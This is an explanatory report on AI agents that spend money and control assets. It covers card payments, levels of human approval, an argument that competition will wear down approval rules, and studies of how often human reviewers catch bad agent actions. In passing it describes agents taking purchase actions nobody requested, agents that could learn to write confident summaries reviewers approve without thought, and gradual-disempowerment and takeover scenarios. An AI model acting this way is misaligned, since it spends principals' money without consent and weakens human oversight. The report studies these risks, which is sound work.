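# Commercial pressure to let AI agents spend money and control assets without human approval

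## What it means for an AI agent to spend and hold money

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal that a person or firm has given it. If the agent has access to a payment method, those steps can include buying things. The agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for and whose money it uses. The UK government's *Modernising payment services consultation* (July 2026) describes agents that find products, compare options, start a purchase and complete the payment, for businesses as well as consumers.

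*Agentic Payments* (2026), published by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes highly autonomous agents that choose the means, timing and route of a payment, then trigger it without asking a person again. They act within a mandate, a standing instruction that lets an agent make payments on stated terms. The Bundesbank says such payments still have only a small share of the market. Some consumer products instead require a person to approve each purchase before the agent makes it. People disagree about whether this approval step will last under commercial pressure, and much of the disagreement depends on where the step occurs in an ordinary payment.

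### How a card payment works

Suppose someone buys a $100 pair of running shoes from an online shop with a Visa card. The bank that issued the buyer's card is called the issuing bank. The acquiring bank receives card payments for the shop. Visa runs the network that carries messages between the two banks. (American Express and Discover also run networks, but they act as both banks too.) The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024) divides processing the payment into authorization, clearing and settlement.

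The buyer enters the card details and presses the pay button. The shop's payment system sends the details through a processor to the acquiring bank, which passes them over the card network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank checks the account for sufficient funds and signs of fraud. It may also ask for extra authentication before it decides, a step included in the outline of a card purchase by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). The decision goes back along the same route, and the shop completes the sale if the bank approves.

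No money has moved between the banks at this point. Clearing transfers information about the purchase and settlement transfers the money, according to *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (2013), a record of a tutorial that Mastercard officials gave to Federal Reserve analysts. Together they usually take one to three business days, though the shop's bank generally credits the shop sooner. The shop pays a fee for this, typically 1% to 3% of the price, so at 3% it keeps $97. If the shoes never arrive, the buyer can complain to the issuing bank. If that bank finds the shop at fault, it takes the money back through the shop's bank. This is called a chargeback.

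A buyer consents to an online purchase by pressing the pay button with the goods and the price on the screen. If the system requests extra authentication, the buyer has a second chance to stop. Computers have ordinarily done the rest for decades, so in a routine card purchase the buyer is often the only person who looks at the payment before it goes through.

"Authorisation" has two meanings. For banks, it means that the issuing bank approves the payment. Under UK payment law, as set out in Better Regulation's *Regulation 67 Consent and withdrawal of consent*, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. A thief with a stolen card may well get the issuing bank's approval even though the cardholder has consented to nothing. Authentication concerns identity. The EU and UK rule on strong customer authentication (SCA) requires a payer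 to prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, for most electronic payments. Although a fingerprint is good evidence of who approved a purchase, it is rather poor evidence that they checked what they were buying.

### The same purchase made by an agent

The same buyer might instead ask an agent for running shoes in a certain size, under $120, with delivery by Friday. The agent searches, compares, picks a pair at $100 and fills the basket. In ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, the agent must then wait for the buyer's approval. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that the buyer reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The buyer therefore still consents to a specific basket at a specific price. The card network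 then issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number, but the charge goes to the real card, as Pogorelec explained in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). The banks and the network then process the payment as before.

Other designs obtain consent earlier. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes arrangements in which the consumer authenticates once, while setting up the agent, and the agent later decides what to buy and triggers the payment. According to the article, whether this is lawful depends on whether the set-up satisfies SCA "in substance as well as form".

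Moving the consent also changes what the issuing bank can check. The bank sees a $100 charge from a shoe shop, but not the size, the $120 ceiling or the Friday deadline. Panellists at a banking conference discussed this problem in November 2026, and PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. This gap does little harm when the buyer approves each basket, because the buyer can compare it with the request. Without that approval, the agent could buy the wrong size and the bank couldn't tell from the charge.

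### Four powers

People who speak of agents "having money" may mean any of four powers.

- **Proposing a payment.** The agent assembles an order or drafts a transfer, and nothing happens until a person accepts it.
- **Spending within a mandate.** The agent can commit the principal's money to purchases on terms that the principal fixed beforehand. The terms might include a cap, which is a maximum amount per payment or per period, or an allowlist, which names the only payees the agent may pay. This is spending authority.
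- **Asset authority.** The agent can hold, move, invest or trade assets, whoever legally owns them.
- **Legal ownership.** The owner has title to the asset, which the law recognises, and can keep it, sell it or give it away on the owner's own account.

Finance separated control of assets from legal ownership long before AI agents existed. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) points to asset managers, who trade for clients, and custodians, who safeguard other people's holdings. A fund manager can sell a client's shares without owning them.

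Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond providing information to initiate transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

An agent that fills a shopping basket and waits for approval can only propose purchases, however capable it is and however many shops it searches. A bad proposal just wastes some of the principal's time, unless the principal accepts it. But if the principal taps "approve" without looking, the approval is only nominal, and the agent has something close to spending authority that nobody decided to grant.

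An agent with a monthly budget has spending authority. For example, it may be allowed to spend $200 a month on household supplies at three named shops, without the principal seeing each order before the money is spent. The most it can lose in a month is $200, provided that something other than the agent enforces the cap. It cannot draw on the principal's savings.

Managing a company's cash is the hardest of these cases because it combines two of the powers. The law firm Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that pays every supplier invoice matching an approved purchase order and moves spare cash to the best available account. Paying the invoices requires spending authority and moving the cash requires asset authority, and a company could grant either without the other. For example, an agent might be allowed to move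 $5 million among the company's own accounts but not to buy a $50 software subscription. A spending cap does little to prevent mistakes with asset authority, because a transfer between the company's own accounts spends nothing but can still tie up cash needed for payroll.

The agent owns nothing in any of these cases. The shoes and the card debt belong to the buyer, and the cash belongs to the company. Gong distinguishes the legal principal, who remains a human or an institution, from the operational actor, which may be software. Recognising software as an actor does not require treating it as a legal person. An agent today spends its principal's money, so a law that only barred AI systems from owning property would not change any of the three arrangements.

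An agent can gain extensive control over assets without any change in who legally owns them. The clearest example is a cryptocurrency wallet, where whoever has the private key (the secret code that signs transactions) can move everything in it. An agent with the key has that power regardless of its instructions. Gong therefore calls the ordinary private-key model a poor fit for agents, and argues for wallets that themselves enforce caps, time limits, lists of approved counterparties and a threshold for human approval.

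Some American rules already depend on who controls the money. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues explain in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that state licensing of money transmitters depends on whether a company receives other people's money for transmission or has meaningful control over its movement. A tool that only carries out transactions the user has already authorised is more likely to escape licensing. A platform that holds the wallet keys, or can pause and redirect payments, may come under closer scrutiny. Consumer protection is less clear. Regulation E, the federal rule that protects consumers' electronic transfers from bank accounts, depends on whether a transfer was authorised. According to Klungness and colleagues, it is unresolved whether giving an agent access to an account counts as authorisation. The rule also leaves open what happens when the agent breaks its instructions.

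### The ladder of approval

Principals can choose how much control to keep over an agent's spending. The usual arrangements range from having a person approve every payment to having someone check the statement afterwards.

| Arrangement | When a person decides | The $100 shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Per-transaction approval | Before each payment | The buyer approves this pair at this price |
| Approval above a threshold | Before any payment over a set amount | With a $50 threshold, the agent asks about the shoes but would buy socks unasked |
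| Mandate | Once, when setting the terms | The agent may spend $200 a month on sports gear, and buys the shoes |
| Review after the event | After the money has gone | The buyer reads the statement and keeps, returns or disputes the shoes |

At the top of the ladder, the principal consents to a payment whose details are all known. Lower down, the principal consents to a class of payments, most of which nobody has thought of yet. Ashfords describes this change as turning a one-off instruction into an ongoing mandate. In practice the arrangements overlap. A threshold amounts to a mandate for small payments, and a principal who grants a mandate will usually check the results now and then. Some new payment protocols also have the user sign the mandate cryptographically to record its terms. In *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce*, the payments company GoCardless adapts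 two labels from the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance. The customer is an "approver" when the AI prepares an action and the customer signs it off, and an "observer" when the AI acts within agreed limits and the customer monitors the outcome.

UK consent law permits most of the arrangements on this ladder. Regulation 67 accepts consent to a series of payments, and even consent after a payment, if the payer and the payment provider have agreed to that. A customer who reads a statement and says nothing has not necessarily consented to the payments on it. But consent law does not by itself require a separate click for every purchase. In the UK and the EU, that requirement comes more from the authentication rules.

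The value of reviewing an agent's purchases afterward depends on the remedies available to the buyer. Buyers can often return goods such as shoes. Chargebacks are meant for cases where a shop failed to deliver what it sold, and it is much less clear that they help a buyer whose own agent ordered the wrong thing from a shop that did everything right. Klungness and colleagues warn that consumers who contest an agent's purchases might not have the standard dispute rights.

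### Standing orders, direct debits and agents

Some payments have long been made without anyone approving each one. Under a standing order, a bank pays the same sum to the same payee on set dates. A direct debit lets a named payee collect what the payer owes, so the amount may change but the payee and the reason for paying do not. In both cases the payer has made the choice in advance and the bank's computers repeat it.

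When an AI agent handles payments, its principal sets the goal and perhaps a budget, and the agent decides whom to pay, how much and when. A cloud-computing subscription, by contrast, charges a company every month on the same terms. An agent managing that company's computing costs could monitor usage and prices, then pay a different amount, delay payment or switch suppliers.

A standing order with a mistake in it repeats the mistake every month until someone cancels it, so a payer who checks the first payment knows nearly everything about the later ones. The Bundesbank notes that AI agents decide probabilistically, so their decisions are not always predictable or reproducible. An agent may therefore pay the right supplier for eleven months and the wrong one in the twelfth.

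The boundary is not sharp. A script that buys whenever a price falls below a set level chooses only when to buy, while a trading algorithm may choose much more. For his own subject, financial dealings between agents, Gong looks at whether software has the power to transact and pays little attention to how sophisticated it is. A simple script that can move assets may fall within his scope, while a sophisticated customer-service bot that cannot create obligations falls outside it.

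A merchant-initiated transaction (MIT) is a payment that the merchant triggers under an earlier agreement with the customer, such as a gym's monthly fee, and it can go through without fresh strong customer authentication (SCA). Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, interprets the EU Council's position on the draft Payment Services Regulation to mean that a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request does not qualify as an MIT, while a payment under a standing mandate that the customer gives to the merchant itself still does. On that reading, the gym could keep collecting its fee without a new check, but an agent that shopped around for a different gym each month could not rely on the same rule.

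## The argument that competition will wear down limits on agents

Some writers expect companies to compete by removing human approval, and expect legal limits on agents' spending and ownership to give way however lawmakers word them. The argument has five premises:

1. Approval costs more than it saves on a growing share of transactions.
2. Companies that drop approval gain an advantage.
3. Their rivals must follow or lose business.
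4. Those who gain can change, narrow or empty a rule that requires approval.
5. No opposing force is strong enough to hold the rule in place.

The conclusion depends on all five. For instance, companies might find a rule expensive and still obey it for decades because they can't get it changed.

### Where the argument comes from

The first three premises appear in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Natural selection needs only a varied population, some resemblance between generations, and different rates of spread. Hendrycks argues that AI agents meet all three conditions because agents differ, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers adopt some more than others. Competition would then spread whichever agents win business, even if nobody likes the overall result.

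Hendrycks illustrates this with a story he labels speculative. People check an agent's work carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, companies remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". They start to set open-ended goals and give agents access to bank accounts to pursue them. Companies that resist these changes lose out to competitors.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025) extended the argument to politics. As summarised in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), it argues that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power. AI systems replace them first as workers and then as decision-makers. A state that relies less on its citizens' labour also has less reason to represent them.

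The argument applies to money because people influence companies by deciding where it goes. Buyers influence what companies produce, and investors influence which companies grow. If agents make more of these decisions, people could lose much of that influence even if they still legally own all their money. They would then have less economic power to support limits on agents.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes an extreme version of this argument, a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. If the market cannot perfectly distinguish normal machines from "mutants" that copy themselves too fast, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. Shopping agents don't copy themselves, so the model has little direct bearing on them, but in it ordinary market prices lead to an outcome that no human buyer would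 choose.

### Whether approval costs more than it saves

Asking for approval uses a person's time and makes the agent wait. As agents get faster, the wait becomes a larger share of the total time. Suppose an agent takes 50 minutes to compare suppliers and a person takes 10 minutes to approve the order. Removing the approval step shortens the job by a sixth. If a faster agent needs only 5 minutes, removing that step shortens the job by two-thirds.

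This is an instance of Amdahl's Law, a rule from computing about how the slowest stage limits a process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) applies it to AI research, citing Anthropic's report that sessions with its model Claude are around 80% idle time, spent waiting for human input. Purchases are often less urgent than research, though. For example, a buyer who wants shoes by Friday loses nothing if the order waits until lunchtime for approval.

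Human approval may also offer less protection than it seems to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the skills a reviewer needs.

Even careful buyers may prevent only part of the harm if they check only some of their agents' purchases. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a platform and sellers that learn to exploit biases in shopping agents. The harm to consumers is 37.1% on the model's measure when nobody overrides the agent. It falls to 29.7% if consumers ignore a fifth of the agent's recommendations and pick the best product themselves, and to 15.1% if they ignore half.

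But a company can require approval for some transactions and not others. Someone who stops reading requests when there are forty a day might read two carefully. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against asking too often and suggests adding some friction to the requests that remain. A company could reserve approval for large or unusual payments, where catching one mistake is worth many interruptions. Even if approval stopped being worthwhile for most transactions, it might still be worthwhile for the payments that account for most of the money.

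Better agents could change that too. Hadfield and Koh cite Zhong (2025), who found that in simple yes-or-no problems, the last decision in a chain should go to whoever has the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced. Hadfield and Koh think this is likely to be a person at present, but they don't consider it inevitable.

The argument assumes that human approval will stop being worth its cost as agents improve. A company could test this by requiring approval for a random sample of payments and comparing the losses on those with the losses on the rest. If reviewers kept preventing enough losses to cover the cost of their time, even as agents improved, the assumption would be false for those payments.

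### A game with two firms

The next two premises concern competition, and a small game illustrates them. Companies A and B sell shopping agents, and each must decide whether to keep requiring human approval for each transaction. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars, and all the numbers are invented.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 14 |
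| **A drops approval** | A 14, B 4 | A 7, B 7 |

If only one of two rival companies stops requiring human approval, it takes customers from the other. If both stop, neither takes customers from the other. Both charge lower fees because they save time, and some people stop using agents after bad purchases.

If B keeps approval, A earns $14 million by dropping it and $10 million by keeping it. If B drops approval, A earns $7 million by dropping it too and $4 million by keeping it. A therefore earns more by dropping approval, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both drop approval and earn $7 million each, although they would each have earned $10 million if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

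The profits of a company that drops human approval are already net of the $1 million it pays to compensate customers for wrong purchases. Suppose the law raises that liability to $6 million and nothing else changes.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 9 |
| **A drops approval** | A 9, B 4 | A 2, B 2 |

Now A earns more by keeping approval, whether B keeps it ($10 million against $9 million) or drops it ($4 million against $2 million). The same is true for B, so both keep it. With these numbers, both companies drop approval if the liability is below $4 million, and both keep it if the liability is above $5 million. In between, one drops it and the other keeps it, because dropping approval earns a company more only if the other company keeps it.

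That liability may be hard to impose. As Hadfield and Koh point out, few legal systems hold people responsible for actions they could not foresee or control, and even strict product liability has exceptions. Someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" cannot foresee much of what it will do. One option Hadfield and Koh discuss is to register every contract-making agent to a person or company that is responsible for all its actions. They expect agents to need new liability rules.

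The capacity for human oversight is also hard to prove. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) considers the EU AI Act's requirement that humans oversee high-risk systems. Good results don't show whether anyone was capable of overseeing the system. In Bauer's formal model, a provider can prove that capability only by promising to pay if something goes wrong, and it is unsettled how large a promise the courts would enforce.

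Liability could also lead companies to keep approval in name only. A company might keep an "approve" button mainly so that the customer who presses it bears the loss. *Intelligent AI Delegation* uses the term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements in which people without meaningful control are there just to absorb liability. In the game, such a company would still count as one that keeps approval.

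### Whether customers and rivals behave as the game assumes

The game assumes that customers move to the company that stops asking for approval. Some may instead pay to keep control over their own money. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, notes that many consumers like to have a human prepare their taxes in case of an audit. He expects companies to overcome such resistance by splitting the service, with a machine preparing the return and a person handling any audit. Similarly, a shopping service could reorder detergent without approval but request it for a laptop. Many purchases would then need no approval, but customers would still approve most of the ones they worry about.

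Existing products are weak evidence of what customers want. ChatGPT Wallet requires users to approve each basket, but a company might do that to satisfy payment law or to limit its own risk. Better evidence would come from a market where agents that require approval and agents that don't are both legal and cost the same. If customers there stayed with the agents that require approval, or paid extra for them, companies would gain no advantage by dropping the requirement.

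Even if there is an advantage, rivals may have time to wait. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI capabilities. A company can buy an agent in an afternoon but still need years to rewrite its contracts and retrain its accounts staff. Meanwhile, its competitors can see whether early adopters are making money or running into problems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that adoption in safety-critical areas lags far behind invention, largely for safety reasons.

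This objection is mainly about speed. A ten-year delay would give lawmakers time to act, but human approval could still disappear afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues don't defend every existing check either. They criticise people who treat present institutions as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

Evidence from AI development is mixed. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, linked competitive pressure to shorter timelines for governance. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. People at the leading AI companies still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, though Pistillo and colleagues think the companies may soon start delegating those too.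 So far, this intensely competitive industry has automated routine review much faster than its largest decisions, and payments could follow the same pattern.

The claim that rivals must follow would look wrong if some companies kept requiring human approval for years after their competitors dropped it, without losing customers or profits.

### How a rule can lose its effect

The argument turns from markets to law in its fourth premise. A limit erodes when it loses practical effect, which can happen in five ways. One such limit would be a law requiring an agent to get its principal's approval for every payment above $50.

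| Form of erosion | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeal | Lawmakers abolish the requirement |
| Looser threshold | Lawmakers raise the $50 to $500 |
| Exemption | Lawmakers exclude groceries and leave the rule in force for everything else |
| Reinterpretation | A court accepts one monthly mandate as approval of every purchase under it |
| Nominal approval | Buyers tap "approve" without reading |

Repeals, new thresholds and exemptions usually appear in published rules, as with the SCA exemption for some low-value payments. Someone who reads only the statute will miss changes that don't alter its wording, such as when a rule is reinterpreted or when people approve transactions in name only.

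Fagan uses company directors' duty to oversee the business as an example of how reinterpretation might happen. If software becomes better than human tax specialists, he thinks directors could probably meet that duty without having a person check its work. They would just need to make sure that the software stayed better than people, perhaps by confirming that it was up to date. Nobody expects an accountant to check a pocket calculator by hand. Fagan concludes that the erosion of oversight is "just a matter of time", though his argument assumes that machines will surpass people at the tasks in question, including monitoring.

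The political version of the premise depends on lobbying. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a loop in which companies use growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion, and so gain more economic power. But companies other than those that profit from agents have influence too. A bank that has to refund bad payments may lobby to keep human approval. A large company may welcome an expensive rule if its smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

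If lawmakers loosen a rule by raising its threshold after losses have fallen, they may simply be responding to better technology. An increase that follows heavy lobbying, with no fall in losses, is better evidence for the premise.

Approval can become nominal without any lobbying, because tired buyers may approve payments without checking them even when every politician supports the rule. A rule that survives while the industry grows and campaigns against it would therefore count against the premise only if people also kept rejecting bad payments at about the same rate.

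### Whether anything can hold the rule in place

Limits on AI seem hard to maintain if many parties would gain by breaking them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that stopping people from using AI would be much harder than pausing its development, because companies, countries and individuals all compete. Hendrycks is slightly less pessimistic. He says coordination could prevent the competitive struggle, but only on an unprecedented scale.

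Payments may be easier to control than AI use in general. Most online purchases pass through banks and a few card networks, so a regulator can enforce a limit there without finding every agent. Cryptocurrency weakens this control because people and agents can send it without a bank.

Jedlička objects that gradual disempowerment scenarios include only feedback that makes the risks worse and leave out the opposition that large social changes tend to provoke. People who lose money or jobs because of agents may organise and demand stricter rules. Jedlička draws on the history of technology to show that such reactions can redirect a trend, but that doesn't mean they will come in time or succeed.

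Others trust existing political power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities called "A-corps" to clarify who is liable for AI agents. It answers the worry that A-corps would accumulate resources and disempower people by arguing that humans would still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would question how much those powers would matter once the state no longer depends on its citizens' work. This is probably the deepest disagreement in the debate, and evidence about payments alone can't settle it.

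*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions the assumptions that people couldn't respond to problems as they emerge and that handing decisions to AI is bad. If an agent reliably does what its principal wants, and does it better than the principal could, a rule requiring the principal's approval for every payment may do more harm than good. Owners also have selfish reasons to keep a veto over their own wealth, even if no law requires it.

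A defender of the fifth premise can always reply that a surviving rule just hasn't fallen yet. A fair test would set a time period and a measure of the rule's effect in advance, then look for cases where breaking the rule would have been profitable for the whole period. Restrictions on who may own airlines and banks are useful test cases because investors have had decades to try to weaken them.

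## What human approval costs, and how well it works

Human approval takes up a person's time and makes the agent wait. It can also lose sales, because some buyers give up on a purchase when they meet an extra step. An agent working at night may have nobody to ask, so a request that takes seconds to read can delay a payment by hours.

### Time, delay and lost sales

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds doing so, or about 8 seconds per action. At that rate, someone who gets 40 requests a day would spend a little over five minutes answering them.

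Nobody can check an invoice against an order and a delivery record in eight seconds, so that figure is a poor guide to business payments. If a clerk costs a company $30 an hour and needs three minutes per invoice, each approval costs $1.50, and 2,000 invoices a month take 100 hours.

The wait for human approval is often much longer than the check itself. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *Habituation at the Gate* that as programmers gained experience reviewing code written by AI agents, the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. They think most of this was time in the queue. A payment that needs a busy manager's approval could wait just as long, which matters little for printer paper but a lot for a hotel room that may sell out.

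*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a system for keeping people in control of the cryptocurrency payments that agents make. Software runs eight checks on each payment, including its size, the time of day and the recipient's address, and sends payments that fail to the owner for review. Wang predicts a typical delay of under 200 milliseconds but has not yet reported any measurements. The prediction includes the time the computer takes to check the rules and sign the payment, but not the time a person takes to answer. Review requests expire after 30 minutes by default, so a request made at 3 a.m. will probably be refused by 3:30. Wang concedes that even 30 minutes may be too slow where agents trade rapidly.

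The planned test of AESP uses 1,500 invented requests, 1,000 of them unauthorised. Wang expects the checks to block at least 90% of the unauthorised requests, and to block or query no more than 5% of the legitimate ones. The legitimate requests are all designed to comply with the owner's rules, so the test would reveal little about how often real owners want something their own rules forbid. The test also assumes that the owner answers every review request as well as possible. As Wang points out, an owner who approves everything is protected only by the automatic blocks.

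Lost sales are harder to measure. Simulated purchases can't show how many buyers would give up at an approval screen or an SCA check, because the participants have nothing of their own at stake. A shop could measure this by showing the extra step to a random half of its customers and comparing completed sales between the two halves. Counting the people who leave at that step would overstate the loss, since some would have left anyway, some have noticed a mistake, and a few are attempting fraud.

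The delay when nobody is there to approve an agent's actions is clearest in programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, couldn't start a large task and walk away under the default settings, because the agent kept stopping to ask for approval. Anthropic has since replaced most of these requests with an automatic check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who adopted the check submit about 25% more code changes, and the company Nuro uses it to run research agents overnight. The 25% may overstate the effect, since the customers who adopted the check early may have been the most enthusiastic users anyway. A shopping agent probably benefits less from running overnight without approval, unless it is trying to buy something before a sale ends.

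### What reviewers catch

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of permission requests, and the company's figure in August was 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because an agent that asks only for sensible things should get approval almost every time. Judging how well human approval works requires knowing how often people refuse bad requests.

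Anthropic tested how well human approval works with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

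The testers were working on practice code, so they had less to lose than they would on their own projects. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers, in which case tiredness explains only part of the decline. Anthropic published the results to justify removing most approval requests from a product it sells. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

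Yan's participants did much better. Those who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and approved 94.1% of the ones the task required. But 11 of the 34 approved a $25 airport lounge pass that the task didn't include, and 12 approved $12 of travel insurance.

Two differences between the experiments probably account for much of the gap. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, including the amount of money, whereas Anthropic's testers read computer commands. Bad requests were also more common in Yan's experiment, where they made up 7 in 18, while each of Anthropic's testers got just one. Requests to approve real purchases would be as easy to read as Yan's, but bad ones would probably be much rarer, and people tend to stop looking for things they seldom find.

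Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. A traveller offered a lounge pass may decide they want one. Yan counted the pass as overreach because nobody had asked for it, so the 59.6% may understate how well people protected their own interests.

Reviewers can also fail because the request contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files and links 105 of them to problems with user review. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, and uninformative requests in 31. For example, a request to run a short script may not show what the script will delete. Payment requests are better because they usually name a payee and an amount, but a manager can't tell from "Pay Acme Ltd $4,180" whether Acme delivered anything.

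People do reject proposals when they have something substantial to judge. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. The 39% suggests that many users read the plans, but it isn't a rate of caught errors, because a user may reject a plan as a matter of taste.

### How approval changes with experience

New Claude Code users let the agent work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to an Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The increase could reflect justified trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working.

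Yu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code over seven months, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. (Most other reviews contained only comments.) Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers didn't simply become more lenient.

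Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best. But they didn't measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study. If the code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments was the right response.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a loss of skill that goes beyond tiredness, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who hands a task to an agent practises it less, loses track of how the work is going, and then starts to judge the agent's proposals by how fluent the explanations sound. If developers treat these approvals as signs of success when training the next version, agents could learn to produce confident summaries that people approve without much thought, which would make reviewers even worse.

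In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the irony of automation. As a machine gets better, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare moment when the machine fails.

The evidence varies from step to step. Anthropic's experiment suggests that attention falls within a single session, but a night's sleep might restore it. Yu and colleagues found changes over months, but better code might explain them. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lasting loss of skill largely on research into other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Their position paper includes no new experiment, and they describe the training loop as a potential one.

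This is more worrying for company payments than for household shopping, because the reviewers need to know different things. Someone checking an order for shoes needs to know their own size and budget, and is unlikely to forget either after years of using a shopping agent. An accounts clerk who spots a false invoice may be relying on years of seeing what suppliers normally charge, and that knowledge could fade if an agent handles the invoices.

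A company could test whether reviewing an agent's work makes clerks worse at catching errors by planting false invoices among the real ones for a year. Some clerks would review the agent's work, and others would process invoices by hand. If the reviewers caught fewer false invoices by the end, even when rested, that would be good evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' claim. If both groups declined equally, boredom would be a more likely cause.

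### Asking less often, and asking better

Besides reserving approval for unusual payments, companies can ask at better moments or group related decisions together.

A well-timed question can even save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents on tasks with many steps. In one version, people checked the work only at the end. In the other, a model chose points along the way where the agent should stop and ask. The tasks took 13.54% less time with the intermediate checks, and 81% of participants preferred them, because an early error can spoil every step that follows. A shopping agent might confirm the model of shoe before it compares prices at twenty shops. The experiment didn't include a version without checks, so it doesn't show that approval saves time compared with no checks.

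*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested a way to limit how often agents ask buyers questions, using simulated purchases by 16 AI models. Before each purchase, a separate model judged whether the product information answered the buyer's main concern, such as whether a shoe was wide enough. If it didn't, the agent had to ask the buyer. Under the most permissive instructions, this produced 181 requests, compared with 657 if the agents had asked every time. The check also stopped every purchase in which that information was missing or contradictory. But the researchers wrote the product information to make the gaps clear, and real shop pages may be harder to judge.

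People may also want to be asked for approval more often than such a check would require. Shimizu and colleagues had 15 people play the buyer and say how much the agent could do alone. Even when the product suited the buyer, the price was normal and returns were allowed, participants withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers. The paper also cites a survey of 25,590 people in which about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

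Yan's experiment gives little support to the idea that people study each approval request more carefully when they get fewer of them. In one group, a model let 8 of the 18 actions through and sent the other 10 to the user, including all 7 unrequested ones. These users spent about 12 seconds on each approval request instead of 8, but blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions.

Another group in the experiment set standing rules for spending and other kinds of action before the day began. For spending, 31 of 35 chose to have the agent ask them each time. Participants in this group received about 11 requests each and blocked about 40% of the actions they hadn't requested, the lowest share of the three groups. Fatigue had little time to build up in an 11-minute session, so fewer requests might help more over weeks of real use. But the result shows that people can approve things they never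 asked for even when they aren't overwhelmed by requests.

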